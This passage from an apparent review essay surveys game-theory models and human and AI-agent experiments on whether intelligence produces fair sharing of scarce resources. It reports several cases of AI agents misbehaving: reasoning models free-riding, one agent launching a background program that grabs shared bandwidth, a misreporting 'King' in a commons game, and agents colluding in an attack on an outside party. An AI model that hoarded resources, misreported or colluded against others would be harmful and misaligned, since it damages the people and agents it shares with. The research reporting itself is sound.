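A member who keeps to equal shares can expect 3.33 in total, while one who makes a greedy proposal can expect only about 0.48, because the others soon shut that member out. Even a bribe of the entire dollar is worth only about 1.43 on average, because the member who accepts it can keep it only until somebody else becomes the proposer. Refusing is worth about 4.76, since it leads to half the dollar in most later rounds.

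However, two members can use the same rules to exclude the third before any offence. Each would then collect 5 in total instead of 3.33. The outsider could offer one of them the whole dollar to change sides, but the bribe would again be worth only 1.43. Unlike an outsider in MAD Chairs, this one cannot spoil the members' winnings. Memory and patience can therefore sustain either equal shares or a coalition of two, and the two who would form the coalition prefer it.

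*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three rulers who divide the benefits of office according to their power. Any two can try to remove the third, and they may form a coalition to do so even though both foresee that they will turn on each other afterwards.

### The possibility of meeting someone stronger

One reply to the objection about strength is that no agent can be sure of remaining the strongest. An agent that treats weaker ones well could hope that a stronger one will treat it well. On this view, even a machine that dominated the Earth would have reason to be fair to people, because it might meet an older and more powerful machine from elsewhere.

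Whether this is a good enough reason depends partly on how likely the meeting is. Suppose an agent can take the whole resource at no cost, earning 1 a round, or share it equally and earn 0.5. In each round, there is a chance h that a stronger agent arrives which knows how the first agent has behaved and cares about it. The stronger agent shares equally with a fair agent from then on, and takes everything from an unfair one. Sharing is then the better policy if

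h ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This is about 11% a round when δ = 0.9 and 1% when δ = 0.99. Patience now helps the weak, because it makes a later meeting matter more. If δ is the chance that play continues, the condition is that the agent must be at least 50% likely to meet such a stronger agent before play ends.

The required chance of meeting a stronger agent is lower when an agent gives up little by being fair and expects a large reward for it. If the weak need only 0.05 a round, and a stronger agent would give half the resource to an agent that had left them this much, a 9% chance is enough. If the stronger agent would return only the same 0.05, the required chance is 50% again.

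An agent that sees no sign of stronger rivals may think even 9% is too high. If it does expect a stronger rival, it could also prepare by gathering as much strength as possible, which is a reason to take resources from the weak. The argument for fairness assumes that a good record would protect the agent better than those extra resources.

The stronger agent also has to find out about that record. After a permanent victory, the losers may not be around to report what happened, and the winner can lie about it. Meetings with agents that cannot check the record do not count towards h, because those agents would treat a fair agent and an unfair one the same way.

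A stronger agent needs a reason to treat weaker ones fairly. It might value fairness, or it might worry about meeting an agent stronger than itself. The second reason fails if agents know their exact ranks. The strongest agent has nobody to fear, so it doesn't reward others for being fair. The second strongest can work this out, so it has no reason to be fair either, and the same reasoning continues down to the weakest. Cooperation unravels in the same way when players know which round is the last. Fairness can survive if every agent thinks there may be a stronger one.

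Even then, agents might settle on a different rule, in which each takes everything it can from weaker agents and expects stronger agents to do the same to it. Under that rule, an agent that spares weaker ones gives up resources and gets nothing in return.

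## Human experiments on intelligence, cooperation and taking turns

In the models so far, the modeller sets each player's intelligence. Experimenters can instead measure people's reasoning ability and then watch them play.

The claim that more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games draws heavily on work by the economist Garett Jones. His paper *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008) compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at different American universities. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an entrance test. The comparison covered 36 studies from 1959 to 2003, according to a blog post, *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017). According to an early abstract quoted on Econlib, students at the best schools cooperated about 15% more often than typical college students.

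Jones had each university's average score but not the players' own scores, so he could not tell whether the students who cooperated were the ones with high scores. He also recorded whether each university was private and whether the students played for cash, as he explains in an essay for Econlib. But selective universities may differ from others in ways he did not record.

### Groups sorted by a reasoning test

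Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested individual students at the University of Warwick. The students took Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Two days later they returned to play, with higher and lower scorers in separate sessions. The experimenters did not tell them how the groups had been formed. When roughly 100 participants were later asked to guess, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

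Participants played a series of matches, each against a new anonymous partner from the same session. After every round, the match continued with probability 0.75, so matches lasted four rounds on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 points and the cooperator earned 12.

The two groups cooperated about equally often in the first five matches. The higher-scoring group then rose to between 80% and 90% cooperation, while the lower-scoring group stayed at about 40%. The higher scorers also played faster and so fitted more matches into the 45 minutes, but they still cooperated more when Proto and colleagues compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds.

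Higher scorers were not simply nicer than lower scorers. Both groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When the probability of another round was only 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose.

The payoffs help explain the difference between the two conditions. As with the conditional sharers and constant grabbers in the first worked example, conditional cooperation is worthwhile only if enough of the other players use it too. The table compares that threshold, calculated from the payoffs, with the strategies that Proto and colleagues estimated from the last five matches.

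| Chance of another round | Conditional cooperators needed for cooperation to pay | Conditional cooperators in the higher-scoring group | Conditional cooperators in the lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16% | 87% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 23% |

In the shorter matches, the higher-scoring group was close to the threshold, which may be why one session moved towards cooperation and the others did not. The lower-scoring group was well below it, so defecting was the sensible choice for them.

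With the longer matches, defecting was a mistake in both groups. About 44% of the lower-scoring group always defected and earned about 29 points a round, when conditional cooperation would have earned them 36. However, part of the gap in earnings between the groups came from how the other players in each group behaved. After equal experience, the best available strategy earned about 42 points a round in the higher-scoring group and 37 in the lower-scoring one.

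Personality mattered less than intelligence. Groups of more agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but the difference largely disappeared with experience. More conscientious groups cooperated less, which Proto and colleagues attribute to caution, since a player who cooperates risks the partner defecting.

### Small slips and lost cooperation

Part of the gap between the groups arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. None of the strategies that Proto and colleagues identified called for this, so they treat these defections as errors in carrying out a strategy.

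They compare such errors to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people know a rule but fail to apply it. In one task, people read letters from one side of a screen and have to switch sides when a minus sign appears. People with lower intelligence scores ignore the sign more often, even if they can state the rule when asked.

A small difference in error rates can have a large effect because either player can end a run of cooperation. In a four-round match that starts with mutual cooperation, each player can err in any of the three later rounds. If each errs 2% of the time, 89% of pairs will cooperate to the end. At 8%, only 61% will. Errors can also reduce cooperation in other matches, because people who meet a defector are less likely to cooperate with their next partner.

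To test this explanation, Proto and colleagues compared games where breaking a good arrangement brings an immediate gain with games where it doesn't. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, people played the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and a new game, the battle of the sexes with compromise. The new game is a form of Chicken in which both players can yield and share equally.

| Game | Good arrangement | Immediate result of breaking it | Difference between the groups |
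|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate, for 48 each | Gain of 2 | Higher scorers cooperated much more |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | Both yield, for 48 each | Gain of 4 | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | Both cooperate, for 48 each | Loss of 23 | No clear difference |
| Battle of the sexes | Take turns getting 48 and 25 | Loss of 25 or 48 | Same earnings, but higher scorers took turns more |

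In the first two games, people with higher intelligence scores made significantly fewer errors. In the other two, the effect of intelligence on errors was small or uncertain. This fits the idea that intelligence helps people give up a small gain now for a larger one later.

The compromise game gives the strongest support for the idea that more intelligent players share more equally. If one player insists and the other yields, the first earns 52 and the second earns 12. If both insist, they earn 10 each. In the group with lower intelligence scores, one player more often insisted while the other yielded, which is less equal than the compromise and worth less in total. A player who resisted an insistent partner would have lost only 2 points in that round, far less than a player loses by resisting a hawk in the earlier example.

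### Taking turns in the battle of the sexes

The battle of the sexes is closer to a contest over a prize that only one player can have. One player earns 48 and the other 25 if they coordinate, and both earn nothing if they don't. The players cannot split the better payoff within a round, but they can take turns getting it.

Both groups coordinated about equally often and earned about the same. But the higher-scoring group alternated over 10 percentage points more often, while the lower-scoring group was more likely to repeat the same outcome. Intelligence therefore affected who got the better payoff more than how much the group earned.

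Two players who coordinate in every round of a four-round match earn 292 points between them, whether they take turns or repeat the first outcome. Taking turns gives each player 146 points, while repeating the first outcome gives one player 192 and the other 100. Repetition resembles a caste system, although it lasts only until the match ends and the players get new partners.

As in MAD Chairs, both arrangements are stable even if players don't care about future rounds, because a player who breaks either one alone loses points immediately. But a loser in MAD Chairs can spoil a winner's round without losing points, whereas the worse-off player here gives up 25 points by refusing to yield. The higher scorers took turns more often even though the worse-off player could not protest without this loss.

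Starting to alternate is the difficult part, because the players cannot talk and first have to coordinate by luck, as in Lau and Mui's strategy. Two players who choose at random need two rounds on average, half of an average match, to coordinate for the first time. Once a pair began to alternate, players in both groups rarely broke the pattern.

Players may also teach each other to play efficiently. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) cites several laboratory studies in which players did so, including one by Cason and colleagues (2013). A player who has just had the better outcome can teach by leaving it to the partner in the next round, even before the partner has understood that they are taking turns.

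*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Brocas and Carrillo in which children played the repeated battle of the sexes with others of their own age. Their ability to alternate, which is the efficient and fair outcome in this game, rose steadily with age. Cognitive development could explain this, but older children have also had more practice at taking turns.

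These experiments involved pairs, and turn-taking is harder to arrange in larger groups. Suppose several people want a prize that only one can have in each round, and they settle the order of turns by chance. In each round, those without a place in the order claim the prize at random, with the probability that makes exactly one claim most likely. A sole claimant takes the next place, and the last person gets the final place without a draw. On average, two people need 2 rounds to settle the order, three need 4.25 and five need about 9. In matches that last four rounds on average, groups of three or more would often run out of time.

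This may be one reason participants in Santos-Lang's unpublished sessions failed to take turns. With a shared convention, or a screen that shows whose turn it is, players would not have to rely on luck to settle the order.

### Mixing higher and lower scorers

People seldom deal only with others of similar ability. In their 2022 follow-up, Proto and colleagues ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 214 participants in Heidelberg. Half played in sessions separated by test score, and the others in sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers. The payoffs and the 0.75 chance of another round were the same as before.

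The table compares the separated sessions with the mixed ones over the first 20 matches.

| | Cooperation compared with mixed sessions | Points per round compared with mixed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers only | About 10% more | About 2.5 more |
| Lower scorers only | About 22% less | About 5.6 less |

Lower scorers therefore gained somewhat more from mixing than higher scorers lost. In later matches, the mixed sessions caught up with those of higher scorers, while those of lower scorers stayed behind. Overall, people cooperated more and earned more when the experimenters mixed them.

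If the higher scorers had exploited the lower scorers, mixing would have had the opposite effect on earnings. The earlier Warwick study also had mixed sessions. Higher scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged towards the end. Proto and colleagues concluded that the more intelligent players were probably not taking a surplus from the others.

Higher scorers were less tolerant of defection in mixed groups. If a partner defected while they cooperated, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round than when they played only with other higher scorers. Proto and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not respond to a single defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing one. They rank four common strategies from harshest to mildest: always defect, grim trigger, tit for tat and always cooperate.

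To explain the shift, they modelled populations in which players sometimes make errors. An occasional error lowers payoffs much more under the unforgiving grim trigger than under tit for tat, so rare errors favour tit for tat, especially in long matches. As errors become more frequent, this advantage shrinks and a population becomes more likely to end up always defecting, which remains the best reply to itself at every error rate.

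Sessions with more lower scorers had more errors and harsher strategies, according to the experiment's estimates. Errors became rarer as people gained experience, and lower scorers made fewer wrong choices in mixed sessions than when they played among themselves.

Players become more lenient when they know that the experimenter's computer sometimes changes moves at random. Proto and colleagues suggest that punishing a partner is pointless if the partner couldn't have prevented the error. A harsher response to careless partners may therefore be an attempt to make them more careful.

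### When people know who scored higher

Participants in the mixed sessions did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht and colleagues studied the effect of knowing them in an experiment with 430 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. In half of the conditions, each player saw their own test score and a narrow range containing their partner's, so both knew who had scored higher.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this information reduced cooperation. Higher scorers became about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round of a match. For lower scorers the evidence was mixed, but when the gap in scores was large, both partners cooperated less. Higher scorers' distrust hurt lower scorers, who earned about 2.3 points less in first rounds, but it did not significantly change higher scorers' own earnings.

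Lambrecht and colleagues also used two versions of the battle of the sexes. In the first, with payoffs of 48 and 25, higher scorers insisted on their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points more often when they knew they had scored higher. But pairs coordinated less, so the higher scorers did not get that outcome more often. Lower scorers got their preferred outcome about 6 percentage points less often, and pairs alternated less.

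The second version reduced the smaller payoff from 25 to 12. Higher scorers no longer insisted more when they saw the scores, and lower scorers got their preferred outcome about 5 percentage points more often. Seeing the scores had no significant effect on how often pairs coordinated or alternated.

Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that lower scorers were less willing to yield when the outcome was more unequal, and that this discouraged higher scorers from insisting. The payoffs support this explanation, because a player who refuses to yield to an insistent partner gives up 25 points in the first version but only 12 in the second, more unequal version. Looking only at the current round, insisting is worthwhile if the partner yields at least 34% of the time in the first version, or at least 20% in the second.

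These results only partly support the claim that intelligence leads to fair division. Among players who knew nothing about each other, intelligence was associated with more cooperation and turn-taking. Once the more intelligent players could identify themselves, some tried to take the larger share. They mostly failed, but the players had equal power in the game, and either could leave both with nothing. The experiment does not show what they would have done against partners who could not resist.

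The effect of the information also faded in the battle of the sexes. In the second half of the sessions, Lambrecht and colleagues found fewer differences between the strategies people used with and without it. By then, players may have relied more on what they had seen others do and less on the scores.

### Attention, patience and small stakes

A high score on the matrices may reflect several abilities, including some of the four meanings of intelligence set out earlier. In the Heidelberg experiment, Proto and colleagues tried to separate two of these abilities by distinguishing two kinds of error. They link losing track of what the strategy requires next to working memory, and knowing what to do but pressing the wrong button to inattention. Higher scorers made fewer errors of both kinds, and the relationship was statistically stronger for losing track.

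Another possible explanation, which Jones proposes, is that people with higher IQs tend to be more patient and so pay more attention to the rewards of long-term cooperation. But participants in the Heidelberg experiment learned their total only at the end, so they didn't have to wait longer for points earned in later rounds. An ordinary preference for getting money sooner therefore cannot explain much of the difference there. Higher scorers may still have been better at taking later rounds into account.

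The stakes were also small. In Heidelberg, each point was worth 0.4 euro cents, so defecting against a cooperator earned a player less than one cent more in that round. Participants earned about 23 euros on average, including a participation fee. Someone who gives up a fraction of a cent to keep a partner's goodwill might act differently if a single defection could earn them a large sum.

The participants were students, and in the Heidelberg experiment the lower scorers had estimated IQs between 76 and 106 and the higher scorers between 102 and 127, so some people in different groups were nearly equal in ability. The forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* similarly noted, about Jones's comparison, that intelligence varies less between universities than across the wider population. It also warned against applying the result to artificial intelligence or intelligent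 aliens, which may not share human motives.

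## Language-model agents sharing scarce resources

Experimenters can change one ability of an artificial agent at a time and rerun the same game, whereas they can measure a student's reasoning ability but not change it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this with pairs of small neural networks in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). The networks learned two simple video games by trial and error, each treating the other player as part of its surroundings.

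In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a while. Players can fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove a player from the game for a set time. Hitting the other player earns no reward, but removing them leaves all the apples to the shooter. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. A wolf that catches the prey alone gets a reward, and both wolves get a larger reward if the other is nearby.

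Larger networks fired at rivals more often in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the networks' extra capacity, which helped them learn the more complicated behaviour, whether or not it was cooperative. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples, which hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone.

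The researchers also varied the networks' patience and the amount of past play they could learn from:

| What increased | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | More firing | More hunting together |
| Patience | More firing | Less hunting together |
| Stored experience | Less firing | More hunting together |

Patience probably made sharing less likely in Gathering because firing benefits an agent only later, while its rival is out of the game. The effect resembles the one in the earlier model of a single decisive war, where patience hurt the weaker side. More experience with the other player reduced firing because it helped networks dodge more than it helped them aim. Patience therefore made these agents less cooperative, experience made them more cooperative, and the effect of the third ability that counts as intelligence depended on the game.

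Networks also became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly. Even patient networks didn't learn to fire when apples grew back very quickly, because neither player could collect every apple.

### Turn-taking that fairness scores miss

Players can end with equal totals without having taken turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which bear cubs share one jar of honey. In each round, the cubs start a few steps from the jar and repeatedly choose to approach or wait. A cub that arrives alone gets 100 points. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. As in MAD Chairs, crowding lowers the total payoff, and players can share the wins by taking turns.

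A common fairness score divides the lowest number of wins by the highest. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculate it only for players who have won at least once, because a single player with no wins would otherwise reduce it to zero, however evenly the others shared the wins.

They propose six measures of alternation. The main one, CALT, is the average score over all stretches of n consecutive rounds, where n is the number of players. If each round in a stretch has a single winner, the stretch scores (number of different winners ÷ n)². Ties lower the score. The table applies both definitions to three players, A, B and C.

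| Winners of nine rounds | Fairness score | CALT |
|---|---|---|
| A B C A B C A B C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A A A B B B C C C | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| A B A B A B A B A | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| A A A A A A A A A | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A complete monopoly gets a perfect fairness score because the score compares the only winner with itself. CALT exposes the monopoly, but it rates the arrangement that shuts C out above the one in which each player wins three times in a row. Papadopoulos and colleagues recommend reporting CALT alongside the usual scores.

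The agents in this study used Q-learning rather than language models. Q-learning is a simple method in which an agent keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The table below compares players who moved at random with agents that could see who had won the previous round.

| Players | CALT of trained agents | CALT of random players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
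| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Training made turn-taking worse than chance in groups of every size. With five players, a fairness score based on total rewards was still 0.96, which looks like successful sharing, but random players also score highly because luck evens out over thousands of rounds. On the CALT scale, ten trained agents did as well as a group in which about two took perfect turns and the other eight never won, while ten random players did as well as a group in which about three took perfect turns and the rest never won.

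Alternation improved early in training, while the agents were still making many random moves, and declined as they settled into habits. An agent that gives up a win has to wait several rounds for its next turn, and a simple learner has trouble connecting that turn to the win it gave up. The other agents' habits also keep changing while it learns. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried a deep Q-network, the kind of learner Leibo and colleagues had used, with three players. It scored 0.13, about the same as the simpler method.

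Papadopoulos and colleagues say that the agents with no memory of earlier rounds could have represented a rotation, but this seems wrong. Every round starts from the same position, so a fixed rule without memory or randomness would produce the same winner every time. The agents that saw the previous winner could have followed a simple rule such as "after A comes B", but they failed to find one.

### Early-2025 models at MAD Chairs

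Santos-Lang and Homan tested five language models on MAD Chairs in early 2025. They gave each model the earlier example of five players and four chairs, with buttons in place of chairs, and described the first three rounds. The players could talk to each other, and each wanted to win as much as possible in the long run. The model had to recommend one button for each player in round 4 and each later round.

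Santos-Lang and Homan concluded that all five models failed, but for different reasons:

- GPT-4o mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, from the Qwen family, did not even produce as many winners per round as possible.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet devised the caste strategy.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking devised a rota in which players leave the losing chair one at a time.
- DeepSeek-V3 devised a rule but could not justify it convincingly.

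The criticism of Gemini is harsh. Two of the five players share the losing chair in each round, so under Gemini's rota everyone wins 60% of the time. Turn-taking with debts achieves the same rate when the group stays fixed. The objection that players can cheat a rota applies only if the group or the schedule changes, and the prompt mentioned neither.

In these interviews, each model advised on a plan for all five players and had no winnings of its own. Claude's caste therefore shows that it chose an unequal rule, but not that it would exploit others for its own benefit. Santos-Lang and Homan call the interviews preliminary and do not give the number of trials.

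### Asking for a limited supply

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play for themselves. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit from a system that could supply only one or two. Agents that made a request gained a point if total requests stayed within the supply, and lost a point if they exceeded it and overloaded the system. The payoffs were reversed for agents that held back.

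The agents knew the number of players and the supply, and could see how many agents had asked in the last five to ten rounds, but they could not communicate. With four agents and two units, they could have split into two pairs that took turns asking. Each agent would then have received a unit in half the rounds, without any overload.

Mori and Johnson compared two sets of models in this four-agent game. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. The larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

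| Agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Players who each flip a coin | 31.25% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

Both sets of models overloaded the system more often than coin-flipping would have, and the larger models did worse. Mori and Johnson suggest that the models drew similar conclusions from the same recent history. For example, if demand had been low for two rounds, several agents might expect it to stay low and request resources at the same time.

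They calculate how such similarity affects the variance of total demand. If the decisions of every pair of agents have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent agents. With four agents and ρ = 0.3, it is 1.9 times as large.

Synchronised decisions can't fully explain the larger models' result, however, because these models must also have asked too often. An overload requires at least three requests, so their overload rate of 72.5% implies an average of at least 2.2 requests a round, more than the two units available.

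A group can get stuck in this pattern without anyone trying to exploit the others. Suppose three of the four agents ask. If one of them held back, the other two would get their units, but it would still lose a point. No agent can improve its score by changing only its own move, although the group would score more if only two asked. The agents need a shared convention about whose turn it is, and none of them can create one alone.

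The size comparison is weak evidence about capability. Mori and Johnson's 43 runs differed in several ways at once, including the agents' personality prompts and the method of adding randomness to their choices. They warn that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they give no margins of error.

The prompts themselves had a large effect. In games with three agents and one unit, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents the same personality, using only the larger models:

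| Instruction to every agent | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
| Do the opposite of what most will do | 70% |
| Assume that recent patterns will continue | 81% |
| Expect that the bar won't be too crowded | 89% |

Players who asked at random a third of the time would have caused an overload in 26% of rounds. A sentence or two about personality changed the overload rate by up to 64 percentage points, while the smaller and larger models differed by 19 points. Overload rates do not measure sharing, because cautious agents can avoid overloads by leaving the supply unused.

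The paper's title refers to "tribalism", but its tribes are not coalitions. The agents didn't know who the others were and never agreed on anything. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents into three groups afterwards, according to how they had behaved:

| Group | Proportion of agents | How often they asked | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% of rounds | 35 rounds |
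| Aggressive | 27% | 59% of rounds | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% of rounds | 74 rounds |

The aggressive agents obtained units most reliably, and some conservative agents got nothing in 100 rounds. The outcomes were very unequal partly because of the prompts. Agents told to avoid risk ended up in the conservative group 58% of the time.

Two of Mori and Johnson's figures are hard to reconcile. They classify 19 of the 20 larger-model agents in four-player games as aggressive, and say that the aggressive agents asked during an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If those games had the reported overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent would have asked during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Either the 21% and 72.5% figures come from different runs, or at least one is wrong.

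### When supply is more plentiful

A second experiment suggests that the effect of sophistication depends on how much there is to share. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents play a similar game with a supply of one to six units. The agents ran six very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, and two agents used the same model.

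These models predicted the next demand figure from a list of recent ones and did not reason about the game. A separate program, which was given the supply figure, converted the prediction into a probability that the agent would ask for the resource. An agent could follow its model's forecast or do the opposite, and in the more sophisticated versions it adjusted how likely it was to do each based on experience.

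When the supply could serve fewer than about half the agents, the sophisticated agents caused more overloads than simple random players did. Above that level, they caused almost none. The sophisticated agents tended to divide into two opposing groups of about three, plus one agent on its own. A group whose members all ask at once overloads a supply of two but not a supply of four.

The random players had an advantage because Johnson set their chance of asking to match the supply exactly. The agents didn't know the supply and had to adjust by trial and error. Johnson also programmed the agents in the most sophisticated version to join others with similar tendencies. This reduced overloads when supply was very scarce (by about 12 percentage points with two units) but slightly increased them when supply was plentiful. Johnson acknowledges that it is still an open question whether such agents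 would form groups without this rule.

Johnson reports that some individuals profited while the system failed. With a single unit, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of the time, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. As in the experiment with Mori, an agent also wins if it holds back during an overload. Nobody could use the unit in the overloaded rounds, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points came from holding back. The successful agents mostly avoided losses rather than hoarding the resource.

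### Reasoning models and free-riding

Agents in the request games did badly even by their own scores, but in public goods games a player can gain by taking advantage of others' generosity. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, put models in groups of four. Each could keep its money or put it into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player gets back only half of its own contribution, but if everyone contributes, everyone's money doubles.

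Li and Shirado first varied how OpenAI's GPT-4o made its decision. The model contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58%.

The content of those steps may have mattered as well as their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. Following such a plan is likely to make a model more selfish, even if reasoning under a different plan would not.

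Li and Shirado then compared four models with related versions that reason before answering. They ran each game 100 times. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions in the public goods game | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
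| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude with extended thinking still almost always cooperated, while DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. The ability to reason therefore does not determine how selfish a model is.

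Reasoning had less consistent effects on punishment. o1 paid to punish a player who had mistreated someone else in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-R1 did so in every trial, slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer R1 would accept averaged 22% of the money, compared with 10% for V3. Reasoning therefore made R1 less generous but also harder to exploit, because it refused low offers that V3 would accept.

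Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds together, because single games do not test whether agents understand the value of a lasting relationship. When there is no next round, free-riding earns a player the most. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

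The two models also influenced each other. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began by contributing 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. GPT-4o gradually contributed less and o1 more, until the whole group contributed less than half the time. The o1 players responded to what others did rather than free-riding in every round.

Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, partly so that the models couldn't rely on training text about repeated games. The experiment is therefore a poor test of the claim that intelligent players share once they see their long-run interest. It better tests the worry about agents that are unaware a game will continue, because o1 lost a large joint gain in a game it had not been told would last.

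*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. But high contributions do not always reflect good judgement. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mentions earlier work in which language models kept contributing just as much when the public good returned nothing. Those models may have been giving out of habit, which would also make them easy to exploit.

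### Sharing a common resource

A common resource, such as a fishery, can run out if everyone takes too much. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* describes an earlier study in which groups of language-model agents overused such a resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that two more recent models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral-Large-3, avoided this when all players had equal power, keeping a shared resource going for all 12 rounds in all five runs.

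The same study included games in which a "Boss" or a "King" had more power than the others. Among the five additional models it compared, only Gemini 3.1 Flash maintained full cooperation in the basic game with a King. When the King could also misreport how much of the resource was left, only DeepSeek-V3.2 often kept the resource from running out. Models that shared well as equals did not always do so when power was unequal, which supports the earlier objection about strength. The results do not rank the models by intelligence, because different models did best in different versions.

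Agents may also avoid conflict by interacting as little as possible. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built games from shared code. Two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes, but many conflicted and almost none were accepted into the finished code. Newer models got more of their changes accepted but rarely edited files written by other agents. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both worked on shared code and got most of its changes accepted.

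Dividing up the files reduces clashes, but agents can't do this when they all need the same resource. In another experiment from that account, agents had to manage a queue of tasks with limited bandwidth and no way to communicate. In one run, each agent started a background program that checked the queue 30 times a second to claim bandwidth for itself. The account does not name the model, so this run provides little evidence about the effect of capability.

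Communication and a shared goal can make coordination easier. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes 45 agents that used a common forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and check one another's findings. Groups running Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, both 2026 models, kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. The agents were not competing for a prize, so the experiment shows that they can work together but does not test whether they would share something scarce. Cooperation within a group also does not always benefit outsiders. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that many AI agents had cooperated in an attack on an outside party.

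### Training, prompts and bargaining

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared many models and found that the company behind a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than model size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates were 69% to 71.5% for four leading Anthropic models and 1.5% to 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. But in competitive games, leading models from different companies played similarly.

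This suggests that models with similar strategic skill can treat partners very differently because of how companies train them. The comparison cannot show which part of the training is responsible, because companies differ in their data, their methods and the behaviour they reward.

A model's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is also a poor predictor of how much it will claim in a negotiation. In the same study, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total when they bargained with other models, and those that cooperated more often didn't demand less. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, close to the human average of 40%. OpenAI's newest models offered less and demanded more.

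In the demand game, Anthropic's models asked for 32% to 41% of the total. Two players who make such demands stay within the total but leave between 18% and 36% unclaimed, much like the modest players in Skyrms's model. Both would get more by asking for half. A greedy opponent could take most of what such a player leaves.

Language models may split money equally for reasons other than fairness. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* notes that half may be a focal point, meaning a number that stands out as the obvious choice. A model that splits money equally for this reason might behave differently when the players have unequal claims or when no number stands out.

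Researchers can separate the effects of training and prompts from those of capability by changing the instructions or training of a single model. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) did this with two small models, optimising each for the good of the group. One method, GEPA, automatically rewrites a model's prompt. The table shows how often the models used a common resource efficiently, and the resulting benefit to the group as a percentage.

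| Model and method | Efficient use of the resource | Benefit to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unchanged | 0% | 67% |
| Qwen3-4B with GEPA | 64% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B with a method called CREDIT | 72% | 88% |
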